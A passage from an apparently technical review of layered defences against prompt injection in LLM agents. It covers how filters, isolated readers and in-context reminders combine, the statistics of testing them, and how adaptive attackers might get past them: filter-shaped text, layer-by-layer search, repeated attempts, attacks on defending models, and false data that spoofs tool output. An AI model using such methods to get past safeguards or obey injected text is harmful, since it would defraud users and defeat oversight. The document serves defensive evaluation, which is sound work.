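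Some studies come close to measuring the effect of added layers. *ORBIT* (2026) includes a dual-LLM defence in which the isolated reader's prompt has a line before the tool result that labels it as untrusted. This line is an in-context defence, but the prompt is the same for every attack, so the line's own effect is unknown. *INFUSE* (2026) tests Meta SecAlign and a control modelled on CaMeL's policies, but in separate runs. Only Meta SecAlign, the trained model, measurably improved security, and the control did not include CaMeL's isolated reader.

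The AgentSys results on different models allow an indirect comparison. Without a defence, the standard attack succeeded 51.68% of the time against GPT-4o and 3.79% against the newer GPT-5.1. With AgentSys, the average success rates were 2.54% (31 successful attacks) for GPT-4o and 0.28% (2) for GPT-5.1. This difference between the models is too large to attribute to chance, and their benign utility was similar, at 76.68% and 74.87%. A model's own resistance therefore appears to matter even behind isolation, at least against a static attack.

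However, GPT-5.1 is also a better model than GPT-4o generally, and it presumably ran the validator and the sanitiser too, which could account for some of the improvement. The other models do not follow a consistent pattern. Qwen2.5 7B was less vulnerable than GPT-4o without a defence, at 14.11%, but more vulnerable inside AgentSys, at 3.45%.

There is more direct evidence for in-context defences behind a filter. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) uses injections that blend in with the subject matter around them. One defence paraphrases the untrusted text before the model reads it, which makes it a rewriting filter. The table gives attack success for 90 camouflaged attacks on each model:

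| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Paraphrasing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 14.4% | 6.7% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama | 22.2% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini | 21.1% | 20.0% | 3.3% | 5.6% |

Across the three models, 16 of 270 attacks succeeded with paraphrasing alone and 17 with both paraphrasing and spotlighting. Spotlighting halved attack success on Haiku when it was the only defence, but when it was added to paraphrasing, one fewer attack succeeded on Haiku and two more succeeded on Gemini. With so few successful attacks, the test could easily miss a modest benefit.

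*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that adding in-context defences behind a weaker filter greatly reduced attack success. The rate was 73.2% without a defence, 41.0% with a content filter, and 23.4% once the prompt also marked the boundary between instructions and data and ranked their sources. The filter missed more than half of the attacks that would have succeeded without it, which left many relatively easy ones for the prompt to stop. The tests did not include attacks tuned to the combined defences.

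A third result comes from sandwiching behind MELON, which blocks tool calls that recur in a second run of the agent. *MELON* (2025) reports results for four static attacks on AgentDojo, or 2,516 cases per model:

| Model | MELON: ASR | With sandwiching: ASR | MELON: benign utility | With sandwiching: benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.24% | 0.32% | 68.04% | 76.29% |
| o3-mini | 0.95% | 0.56% | 50.52% | 55.67% |
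| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.27% | 0.72% | 63.92% | 67.01% |

The reminder made little difference on GPT-4o, where eight attacks succeeded instead of six, but it cut the number by over 40% on the other two models. It also raised benign utility on all three, so it may be worth having even where its effect on security is unclear. But MELON checks what the agent is about to do and doesn't keep the attack text out of the agent's context window, so the acting model reads every injection in full. This gives the reminder far more opportunity to help than it would have behind an isolated reader. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks later beat MELON, but they did not test MELON combined with the reminder.

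### How many cases a test would need

Comparing AgentSys with and without an in-context defence on the same benchmark would almost certainly be inconclusive with GPT-4o-mini and the standard attack. An attack success rate of 0.78% on 629 cases would be about five successful attacks, and the count that fits the published percentages is six out of 949. If the added defence stopped three of the six, chance could easily explain the difference. Even if it stopped all six, the difference would only just be statistically significant.

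A standard formula gives the number of cases each version of the system would have to face:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the attack success rate without the added defence and p₂ is the rate with it. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the added defence halves attack success, p₂ is half of p₁, and the formula gives:

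| Attack success without the added defence | Cases needed per version |
|---|---|
| 0.63% (6 of 949) | About 7,400 |
| 0.78% (reported AgentSys average) | About 6,000 |
| 2.06% (reported average under PAIR) | About 2,250 |
| 6.94% (banking suite under PAIR) | About 640 |
| 50% | About 55 |

Running both versions on identical cases can reduce the number of cases needed. At 0.78%, about 2,000 might be enough if the added defence never turned a failed attack into a successful one. Real agents vary between runs, so the actual number would be higher. The 949 cases also share only 35 attacker goals, so a good test needs new goals as well as more runs.

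The standard attack is even less informative on newer models. In *The Devil is in the Context*, none of the selected original AgentDojo attacks succeeded against a recent model, with or without a defence. On the newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model, the same share as against the undefended agent.

With a stronger attacker, the experiment would need far fewer test cases. If an attack tuned to the outer layers succeeded half the time, about 55 cases per version could be enough to detect whether an in-context defence halves that rate, provided the attacker could also adapt to the version that includes the defence.

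## Why one layer's effect depends on the others

An in-context defence that halves attack success when used alone may do better or worse behind other layers, because a filter and an isolated reader change which attacks reach the defence and how much the attacker can still write.

### Passing, crossing and being obeyed

Suppose a line in Hartley's email asks for the clerk's other invoices. Before the acting model forwards them, the line has to pass the filter (F), cross the boundary from the isolated reader (B) and get the acting model to obey (O). The probability of all three is

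P(F) × P(B | F) × P(O | F, B)

where the bar means "given that". The last term is the share of injections that the acting model obeys, counting only those that passed the filter and crossed the boundary. An in-context defence in the acting model lowers this term, and one in the reader lowers P(B | F).

Testing an in-context defence alone measures P(O), the share of all attacks in the benchmark that the model obeys. Multiplying rates from separate tests gives the right combined rate only if the layers fail independently.

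Filtering tends to raise the last term. Suppose 80 blunt and 20 subtle attacks all succeed against an undefended agent. A reminder stops 90% of the blunt attacks and 10% of the subtle ones, and a filter stops 95% and 20%.

| | Blunt | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Succeed against the reminder alone | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Pass the filter | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Pass the filter and beat the reminder | 0.4 | 14.4 | 14.8 |

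About 15 attacks beat both layers, whereas only about 5 would (26% of the 20 that pass the filter) if the layers worked independently. The reminder stops 74% of attacks on its own but only 26% of those that pass the filter, because most of those are the subtle kind it handles badly.

A filter can also change where the remaining injections appear. Rashidi suggests sanitising only the first tool result, since 12 of the 18 successful attacks in that study arrived there. The in-context defence would then face only later injections, which agents often never read, so its success rate would look better even if the model resisted none of the injections it did read.

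A narrow boundary has the opposite effect on the last term. Many successful injections need space for a false explanation, such as why the attacker's task has to come before the user's. If the reader may return only 60 characters, the attacker has room for a command but little justification, and reminders and training probably handle bare commands best. If the reader returns only an account number, the last term is zero with or without an in-context defence.

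Theory doesn't settle which effect is larger. The AgentSys ablation doesn't either, because it reports overall attack success and not the separate terms.

### When layers fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for two layers that process the same text:

ASR₁₂ = p₁p₂ + ρ √[ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that beat each layer alone, and ρ is the correlation between the layers' failures. At ρ = 0 the formula reduces to p₁p₂. In the invented example, ρ is about 0.55, which raises the result from 5% to 15%. Even when the correlation is positive, an added layer still helps whenever it stops an attack the other one missed.

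Layers can fail together because some attacks are easier than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards against jailbreaks, mainly on Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023. When they ran one attack twice on the undefended model, much the same harmful requests worked both times, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had failures that were measurably more correlated than that. The researchers also tested the safeguards one at a time and used the results to estimate how often attacks would succeed against the whole stack. The estimate was too low in every comparison precise enough to tell.

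Defences against prompt injection probably have similar shared causes of failure. If the clerk's task already involves a payment, an attack that redirects the payment will look reasonable to a filter, a validator and the acting model.

How a layer works also affects how much it adds to the others. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested gates that decide whether an agent's proposed action may run. One gate was a set of 174 pattern rules in ordinary code, and the others were language models acting as judges. On 560 actions that a gate should block, the rules missed 13.4% and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed the same action in 1.3% of cases, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. But two judges that each missed 10.5% both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, when 1.1% would be expected.

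An LLM filter followed by a reminder resembles the two judges, since both defences depend on a language model interpreting the attacker's text correctly. A format check on the reader's answer is more like the rules. But the comparison is loose, because Yang's gates examined actions instead of incoming text and faced no adaptive attacker. On one outside collection, the rules missed over half the cases, and their failures were no longer close to independent of the judges' failures.

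Yang also found that a layer's accuracy alone is a poor predictor of what it adds to the other layers. Extra rules reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* also supports combining different kinds of defence. A stack of defences that all relied on the model still leaked secrets during 5,000 attacks, though its worst leak was much less severe than the worst from any one of those defences alone. A filter on the model's output prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks.

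Even so, designers sometimes multiply the layers' bypass rates. *CivicShield* (2026), a layered design for government chatbots, combines rates estimated from other studies into an overall bypass rate of 0.045%. The paper describes this as an idealised best case and adjusts it for correlated failures among layers that interpret meaning. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the assumed correlation, which would have to be measured on the finished system.

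### Every combination of three layers

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* gives enough data to check independence directly. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that the chatbot fetches documents from a knowledge base before it answers. The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and averaged the results over the three models. It tested these layers:

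- The input screen (L1) checks the user's message with pattern rules and a trained classifier. It doesn't check retrieved documents.
- The provenance layer (L2) tags each part of the prompt as coming from the system, a retrieved document or the user. An added instruction tells the model to refuse commands that conflict with a higher-ranked source. The layer also scans retrieved text for explicit commands, and removes or flags what it finds.
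- The output audit (L3) checks the finished answer for signs that an attack has worked, such as leaked parts of the developer's instructions.

The tags and the added instruction are an in-context defence. Oddly, they give retrieved documents higher priority than the user, the reverse of OpenAI's instruction hierarchy.

If the layers acted independently, the attack success rate for a combination would be the undefended rate multiplied by the share of successful attacks that each layer leaves on its own. For all three layers, that is 71.4% × (44.2/71.4) × (51.8/71.4) × (38.6/71.4), or about 17.3%.

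| Layers switched on | Measured ASR | Predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | |
| L1 | 44.2% | |
| L2 | 51.8% | |
| L3 | 38.6% | |
| L1 + L2 | 31.5% | 32.1% |
| L1 + L3 | 26.7% | 23.9% |
| L2 + L3 | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| L1 + L2 + L3 | 11.3% | 17.3% |

The full system stopped more attacks than it would have if the layers' effects were independent. The provenance layer cut the attack success rate by 27% on its own, by 29% when added to the input screen, by 42% when added to the output audit, and by 58% when added to both. In percentage points, its effect shrank from 19.6 alone to 15.4 when added to both, because there were fewer successful attacks left to stop.

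This is encouraging for layered defences, but the improvement doesn't come from the input screen, since the provenance layer did about as well with only that screen added as it did alone. The comparison is only weak evidence against the selection effect, because 100 of the 284 test attacks arrived in retrieved documents, which the input screen doesn't check.

Most of the improvement appears once the output audit is on, possibly because the audit and the provenance layer stop different kinds of attack. The audit is particularly good at catching leaked instructions, while the provenance layer is meant to stop attempts to change the chatbot's behaviour. If one layer stopped every attack of one kind and the other stopped the rest, the pair would stop every attack even though each layer looked mediocre alone. The input screen and the audit both target leaks, which may be why that pair did slightly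 worse than predicted. Neither explanation involves a narrow boundary, since the audit acts after the model has read everything.

The study has several weaknesses:

- All the attacks were static. Someone who knew the pattern rules and the classifier's threshold could write around them.
- The difference between 17.3% and 11.3% is about 17 attacks out of 284, some of which could be due to chance. Many of the attacks are also paraphrases of one another, so there is less independent evidence than the count suggests.
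- The provenance layer is partly a filter. The study always switched the scanner and the tags on together, so the 58% doesn't belong to the in-context defence alone.
- Some figures don't fit together. The listed sources supply 2,240 attack texts, but the dataset contains 2,840. The full system wrongly blocked 4.8% of harmless questions, compared with 5.1% for the input screen alone, even though the other layers can only add blocks. The paper explains this by saying that fewer injections reach the audit, but harmless questions contain no injections.

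The paper also claims that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual ones. Used alone, the layers reduce attack success by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, or 79.6 in total, but together they reduce it by only 60.1. No combination could have matched the sum, because the attack success rate was only 71.4% without the layers.

The researchers examined 32 attacks that succeeded against the full system. They attributed 12 to new phrasing that got past the input screen's classifier, eight to implicit instructions that the document scanner missed, seven to changes of persona too small for the audit to flag, and five to attacks spread over several turns. The last group is puzzling because the study tested each attack as a single turn.

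The eight implicit instructions look most like the selection effect. In one, a retrieved FAQ entry ends with a bracketed remark suggesting a different style of reply. The scanner checks for explicit commands, so it passes the remark, and the model may fail to recognise it as an injection for the same reason. But each of these attacks got past every layer that could have stopped it, and the researchers attributed its success to only one of them. They also didn't count how many implicit instructions got past the scanner but then failed against the tags, and that count is needed to estimate the last term in the formula.

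### Text shaped to pass a filter

Another way to look for the selection effect is to write attacks tailored to a particular filter and try them on in-context defences. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) did this in *MINE* while testing their own filter, but they never put an in-context defence behind it.

MINE keeps the passages most relevant to the user's question and drops the rest, without trying to recognise injections. It divides the text into spans of one or more sentences, each at least 50 characters long, and a small model turns the question and each span into embeddings. MINE then looks for a set of spans with a high value of

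−½ log(1 − s²) − αV

where s is the similarity between the question's embedding and the average embedding of the chosen spans, and V measures how widely the spans scatter around that average. The left-hand term estimates how much information the spans share with the question, under a simplifying statistical assumption. The constant α, set to 0.4, determines how much scatter counts against the set.

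Because trying every possible set of spans would take far too long, MINE starts by giving all the spans equal weight, then adjusts the weights over 20 rounds to raise the score. It keeps the five highest-weighted spans from a short text or the 40 highest-weighted from a long one, and puts the most relevant first. The model is then prompted to answer using only this evidence, which is itself a mild in-context defence.

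Much of MINE's protection comes from its penalty for scatter. On short texts with a small Llama model, 11.96% of attacks succeeded without the penalty and 0.46% with it. On a larger Llama model, ranking spans only by their similarity to the question let through 7.64% of attacks, compared with 0.55% for MINE.

If the clerk asked for Hartley's bank details, MINE would probably drop a request for other invoices and keep the sentence with the account number. To get an instruction past MINE, an attacker therefore has to make it look like part of the answer.

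Phan and colleagues put injections at both the start and the end of the document. They rewrote the first to match the document's topic. The second was a short version of a conversational attack, which moves gradually from the document's subject to the attacker's request. Each injection fitted into one span, so MINE couldn't separate the instruction from the innocent-looking text around it.

They tested the result on Llama 3.1 70B with 694 questions, each paired with a short text and an expanded version averaging about 4,000 words. In the table, "ordinary" is the average over five static attacks, and "shaped" is the attack written to pass MINE.

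| Defence | Short, ordinary | Short, shaped | Long, ordinary | Long, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.49% | 90.20% | 75.53% | 98.85% |
| Warning not to follow instructions in the data | 43.14% | 61.10% | 81.44% | 98.27% |
| Warning about malicious content | 51.10% | 80.12% | 80.35% | 97.98% |
| Spotlighting | 56.60% | Not reported | 57.96% | Not reported |
| Sandwiching | 29.39% | 16.28% | 25.47% | 39.77% |
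| MINE | 0.55% | 4.76% | 0.43% | 23.20% |

The shaped attack was stronger even without a defence, so the raw success rates exaggerate how much it weakened the in-context defences. A fairer measure is the share of otherwise successful attacks that still succeed with each defence in place. On short texts, the shaped attack raised that share from 61% to 68% for the warning not to follow instructions and from 72% to 89% for the warning about malicious content. On long texts, neither warning helped against either kind of attack. These results fit the idea that text written to pass a filter is also harder for an in-context defence to stop.

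Sandwiching fits this pattern less well. On short texts it left 42% of the ordinary attacks but only 18% of the shaped ones, while on long texts it left 34% of the ordinary attacks and 40% of the shaped ones. The original conversational attack succeeded against sandwiching 79.68% of the time on short texts and 69.16% on long ones, far more often than the shaped attack that includes a compressed version of it. Perhaps compressing the injection into one span made it much less persuasive, as a narrow boundary should. The two attacks differ in other ways too, so this explanation is tentative.

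Shaped texts also don't always pass MINE. The filter still stopped most of the short ones, and Phan and colleagues don't report which injections passed. If sandwiching still let through 40% of the attacks that passed MINE on long texts, the combined rate would be about 9% instead of 23%. But those attacks might be the ones sandwiching handles worst, and the 40% figure comes from one attack on one model.

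Phan and colleagues call MINE the only usable defence against the shaped attack. That seems a little overstated for short texts, where sandwiching let through 16.28% of attacks and kept accuracy at 79.97%, compared with 85.45% for MINE. The claim is more convincing for long texts.

MINE was also tested with tool-using agents on InjecAgent, after changes to how it splits and selects text so that it could handle structured tool results. Against static attacks with Llama 3.1 70B, the attacker's tool call appeared in 2.06% of valid responses with MINE and 11.96% with sandwiching. With MINE, 90.2% of responses were valid, compared with only 77.8% with sandwiching.

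### What it means to switch a layer off

Most studies estimate a layer's contribution by removing it and rerunning the test. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) shows that this method can be misleading. It tests BARBICAN, a gateway the same group built for tool calls, which works with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools.

BARBICAN's early layers use pattern rules and semantic scores to settle the clear cases. They send borderline prompts to a small neural classifier, and by default the gateway blocks anything still unresolved. The researchers ran 25,000 prompts through it, half of them attacks, and compared two ways of measuring what the classifier contributes: deletion, which switches the classifier off, and substitution, which leaves everything in place but replaces the classifier's answer with a constant.

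| Change to the classifier | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Off, with borderline prompts treated as allowed | 674 |
| Off, with borderline prompts left unresolved | 135 |
| Off, using the gateway's own fallback | 12 |
| On, always answering "malicious" | 12 |
| On, always answering "benign" | 140 |

The deletion figures differ by a factor of 56 because a layer can be turned "off" in several ways. Treating the 7,453 borderline prompts as allowed moved them to a different set of rules. A later check blocked 6,767 of them again and let 686 through, 12 of which the normal gateway also lets through. The other 674 reflect the effect of sending borderline prompts down a different path, and are little evidence of how well the classifier judges them.

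Replacing the classifier leaves the path through the gateway the same. A "benign" answer could release at most 152 prompts, because the gateway's other rules blocked the rest regardless. All 152 were attacks, so even a perfect classifier could do no better than one that always answered "malicious".

Improving the classifier therefore didn't help. Correcting a fault in how it split text into tokens turned it from worse than guessing into fairly good. But the share of attacks the gateway caught fell slightly, from 80.67% to 80.34%, because the corrected classifier labelled more prompts benign, and the only prompts those labels could release were attacks. Prompt Guard 2, a stronger classifier, correctly labelled 202 borderline prompts benign in the same position, but the gateway released none of them. When the same model was used in an earlier layer, where its scores affected which prompts counted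 as borderline, it changed 1,015 decisions, and the gateway caught more attacks with fewer false alarms.

The result depends on BARBICAN's design, in which almost 97% of borderline prompts are attacks. The researchers also simulated a gateway built from public classifiers, where 48% of borderline prompts were attacks. In that simulation, the final classifier made 519 more correct decisions than giving every prompt whichever single answer was right more often, and deletion and substitution had effects of similar size.

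An in-context defence is easier to remove cleanly than BARBICAN's classifier, because deleting a reminder from the isolated reader's prompt doesn't change where the email goes. Substitution would still be useful, because it can show the most that any defence in the reader could achieve. A tester could replace the reader with a program that always returns the value the attacker wants, and then with one that always returns the correct value. The difference in attack success between the two is that upper limit. If the bank connection already rejects unverified accounts, the difference could be close to zero for fraudulent transfers.

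Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also reviewed 19 layered defences against prompt injection. Sixteen measured the contributions of parts by removing or isolating them, and five tried a different model in one of the layers. None of the 19 replaced a layer's answers with a constant or reported what proportion of the text reaching a later layer was malicious. Only one fully explained what happened to a layer's inputs when that layer was off. These omissions are consistent enough to matter, although the review wasn't systematic and the researchers used a language model to help classify the papers.

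The same problem affects the input screen in the sample's chatbot study. The screen flags suspicious messages for the output audit, which can send them to a person for review. Switching the screen off also removes those flags, so the test measures the combined loss of the screen and part of the audit.

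## How adaptive attackers respond to several layers

An attacker who knows about the filter, the isolated reader and the in-context defence must either get an injection past all three or find a way round them. The likely responses fall into six classes.

| Response | What the attacker does | Where the strain falls |
|---|---|---|
| One text for every layer | Looks for wording that passes the filter and still persuades the models behind it | The in-context defence, which receives the wording the filter missed |
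| Layer-by-layer search | Solves one layer, keeps the solution and moves on to the next | Any layer whose refusals the attacker can recognise |
| False data | Supplies false facts or criteria instead of instructions | The isolated reader, and any policy on where values come from |
| Attacks on defending models | Aims the text at the filter's model, a validator or a model that writes policies | The in-context defences inside those models |
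| Uncovered channels | Causes harm through something that no layer checks | None of the layers |
| More attempts | Keeps trying | Every layer that stops most attacks but not all |

### What an outsider can see

Nasr and colleagues' search attack received the agent's output and a score after every attempt. A fraudster who emails the clerk gets far less feedback. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits its attacker to roughly what such a person could observe. The attacker plants one text where several users' agents will read it, and learns only how many of those agents carried out the goal. In the supplier's case, the fraudster can count the payments that arrive. If a payment doesn't arrive, the fraudster can't tell whether the filter deleted the injection, the reader ignored it, the clerk refused to approve the payment or nobody opened the email.

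After each count, a language model reads the best texts so far, guesses what kind of defence might be active and writes another text. Against single filters, six rounds of this succeeded more often than AgentDojo's static attack. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, attack success rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter. Attacks on PIGuard succeeded most often when the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in "deal with whatever Hartley's email asks for". The rate was 54.2% for these requests and 17.3% for requests that fully specified the task.

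Ma and colleagues tested ten defences, each on its own. A count of successes should be less useful to an attacker facing several layers, because the first few texts will probably all score zero, and the attacker will learn almost nothing about what to change.

An attacker can learn more by testing attacks on a copy of the system, which is possible because many filters are public and anyone can buy the assistant that the clerk's firm uses. These tests may show which layer blocked an attack, but they can't reveal the clerk's request, the firm's own policies or its list of verified accounts.

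Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, measured how much another kind of feedback, the target's reasoning, helps an attacker. The Google DeepMind team invented 100 tasks in which the attacker had to make a model call an unrelated tool with exactly specified details. Most of these calls would do no direct harm, so the target could not resist simply by recognising a dangerous action. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker and 150 attempts per task, no attack worked on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest target, when its reasoning was hidden. When the attacker could read that reasoning, attacks worked in eight of the 100 tasks. An outsider who sends an email would not normally see the target's reasoning.

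### More attempts

AgentSys let through 0.78% of static attacks. If every attempt had that chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.0078)ⁿ

Suppose that an in-context defence behind the outer layers halved the rate:

| Attempts | At least one success at 0.78% | At least one success at 0.39% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 4% |
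| 100 | 54% | 32% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 98% |

The defence doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs for a 50% chance of success, from about 90 to about 180. That is a real obstacle for an attacker who writes each email by hand, but a minor one if the work is automated.

The extra defence is worth more if failed attempts can get the attacker blocked. Suppose each failure has a 5% chance of leading the firm to block the attacker permanently. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is then about 14% at the original success rate and 7% if the extra defence halves that rate. A defence that only slows an attacker therefore needs some form of detection alongside it.

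Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. AgentSys's 0.78% is an average over many different cases. If attacks always succeed in the same few cases and never in the others, sending the same text again changes nothing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures that show something like this for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. Attack success was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. Independent attempts would have given about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Some cases were evidently much harder than others, and more attempts helped less with those.

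Attackers succeed more often when they can learn from earlier attacks. Kurakin and colleagues ran 16 attacking agents at once, which shared notes and could look up one another's best results. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, it succeeded in 65% of tasks within 150 attempts without any stored strategies, and in 95% when it could save whatever worked and reuse it in later tasks. An attacker who targets many firms that use the same assistant could benefit in the same way, so later attempts may be much more dangerous than the first.

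### A long campaign against nine configurations

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), the researchers put three secrets, including a login token, in the developer's instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacking system running on the same model sent ten requests per round, read the replies and reworked the most successful requests. Each reply scored 0.30 for every secret it contained, 0.10 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for every longer phrase copied from the instructions.

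With sandwiching, one of 250 attacks over 25 rounds caused a leak (0.4%), and that leak scored only 0.05. Over 277 rounds, the leak rate rose to 3.8% and the worst reply scored 0.95. A rate based on one leak is a rough estimate, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase that large.

In all, the researchers made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. In the longer tests, they continued until a reply scored at least 0.9 or 500 rounds had passed:

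| Configuration | First reply scoring 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| No defence | By round 9 |
| Input filter (pattern rules and an LLM classifier) | Round 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | Round 49 |
| Delimiters | Round 84 |
| Ranking of sources in the prompt | Round 247 |
| Sandwiching | Round 277 |
| Input filter and all four prompting defences | None in 500 rounds |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |
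| Everything combined | None in 500 rounds |

With the input filter and all four prompting defences in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks still caused a leak, but no reply scored above 0.10, which is too low for a reply containing a whole secret.

This is some of the best evidence that in-context defences can help behind a filter when the attacker adapts. The input filter failed after about 390 attacks on its own, but with the prompting defences behind it, no reply scored close to 0.9 in 5,000 attacks. However, most of these configurations faced a single long campaign, and the failures came suddenly after many rounds of scores near zero, so a second campaign could have broken the same defence much earlier or later. It is also unclear from this test which of the four prompting defences mattered.

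The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply repeating text from the developer's instructions. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks by the researchers' count, although they describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. This result is partly due to the test itself, because the scoring also looks for exact matches. The researchers acknowledge that if a reply had reworded or encoded a secret, both the filter and the scoring would have missed it. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

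The study tests whether a chatbot can keep secrets from its own user, who sees every reply. It does not test an agent's actions or an isolated reader. A secret is also a known string, so it is easy to check for. A firm cannot check for a fraudulent payment in the same way unless it has something to compare the payment with, such as a list of verified accounts.

### Searching one layer at a time

Suppose a filter and an in-context defence each let through one attempt in 1,000, and their failures are independent. If the attacker sees only complete successes, a blind search for a text that beats both takes about a million attempts on average. If the attacker learns which layer refused and can solve the two separately, the search takes about 1,000 attempts per layer, or 2,000 in total. A third such layer would multiply the million by 1,000 but add only 1,000 to the 2,000.

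*STACK* (2025) examines this kind of attacker in chatbots, where the person making the request may be able to infer whether an input classifier, the model or an output classifier blocked it. The attacker has to get past the stages in order, because a refusal at the first hides how the later ones would have responded. Someone who emails the clerk usually can't tell which stage blocked the message. The layer-by-layer figure therefore applies mainly to attackers who can practise on an accurate copy of the system.

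Knowing which layer refused an injection saves the attacker much less work if they can't keep their solution to one layer while working on the next. In a short email, for example, the same sentence may have to get past both the filter and the reminder, and changing it to beat the reminder may bring back whatever the filter detects.

The figure of a million is just as fragile, because it depends on the layers failing independently. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula for two correlated layers, a correlation of only 0.01 reduces the blind search to about 91,000 attempts. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to about 2,000, the same number needed by the attacker who solves each layer separately. If wording that passes the filter tends to be less persuasive, the correlation is negative and the search could take more than a million attempts.

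A copy of just the filter would also help the attacker. The copy would pass about 1,000 of a million candidate texts, and the attacker would need to send only those to the clerk's firm. The attacker would still have to generate a million texts, but the firm would have far fewer failed attempts to notice. Customising the filter and keeping it private makes this harder.

### One text for several models

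Injected text that gets past every layer has to look harmless to the filter and still make another model act on it. If these aims conflict, adding layers reduces both the number and the strength of the attacks that get through.

Wang (2026), in *AttackEval*, reports a result that seems to show the opposite. Combining two kinds of attack, disguised spelling or encoding and an emotional appeal, supposedly succeeds 97.6% of the time against the strongest of three filters. However, Wang calculated that figure instead of measuring it. The experiment ran 250 handwritten prompts through sets of rules that imitate filters, and counted a prompt as successful if it passed the rules. No language model had to obey it. Of the 25 prompts in each category, 76% of the disguised ones and 44% of the emotional ones passed the strictest rules. The combined rate comes from the formula

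P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂ + ε

where P₁ and P₂ are the two separate rates and ε is a bonus of 0.04 to 0.14 that Wang assumes for attacks that complement each other. Without ε, the result is 87%.

The first three terms give the chance that at least one of two independent texts gets through, so even that lower figure doesn't measure how often a single text with both features would pass. Such a text could set off the check for either feature. If those checks worked independently, it would pass only 0.76 × 0.44, or about 33%, of the time. AttackEval is therefore not evidence that combining tricks defeats layered defences.

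Narisetty and colleagues, who work for the security company LaunchSafe, tested an attack on a defending model. The defence, Progent, uses ordinary code to check each tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes those rules and can loosen them after reading tool results, which makes it an obvious target. Their attack was meant to persuade this model that the malicious action was routine while also getting the agent to carry it out.

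The average attack success rate was 25.8% without a defence, 4.2% with Progent against a standard attack, and 2.6% with Progent against the adaptive attack. The researchers suggest that making the action look routine also made the instruction less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. If so, the attacker faces the kind of conflict a layered defence needs, but the evidence is slight. The researchers tested one handwritten template on a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and acknowledge that the low rate may reflect a weak attack. In the banking suite, the adaptive attack did better than the standard one by about one case per run.

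The AutoDojo results suggest that attackers can exploit language models used in defences. DRIFT checks tool calls against a plan and also uses a language model to judge whether text conflicts with the user's task. On GPT-4o-mini, the static attack succeeded against DRIFT 2.6% of the time and the adaptive attack 6.4%. Ma and colleagues argue that rewording an attack gives no such advantage against CaMeL and ROPE, which track where values come from, as long as their policies are correct.

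Any conflict between disguise and persuasion may also matter less as attacking models improve. Kurakin and colleagues found that three Gemini Flash models, with 150 attempts per task, failed to attack Gemini 4 Argon successfully on any of the 100 tasks. Argon succeeded on 13 when it attacked a copy of itself. It was better than the other attackers at making the unwanted tool call look necessary for the user's task and at wording the request to arouse less suspicion.

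### False data in place of instructions

A false account number with no instruction attached gets past defences that look for instructions. Recent work shows that false data can also mislead a model about who supplied a piece of information or how to make a decision.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, study data that a model mistakes for part of the system's own records. For example, an email tool returns each message with a sender field, which the email service fills in, and a body, which an outsider writes. Text in the body can imitate the tool's format and lead the model to read it as a separate message from a trusted sender. Ordinary software would still read the whole text as one email.

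The agent continues with the clerk's task, and the attack contains no instruction that a filter or a trained model could recognise. Against a set of agent defences on GPT-5.2, attacks with instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases, while attacks with disguised data succeeded in up to 50.0%. Isolation alone doesn't solve the problem, because the reader can also misread the email. Choi and colleagues conclude that tracking the origin of each value can stop these attacks, but only with a detailed policy.

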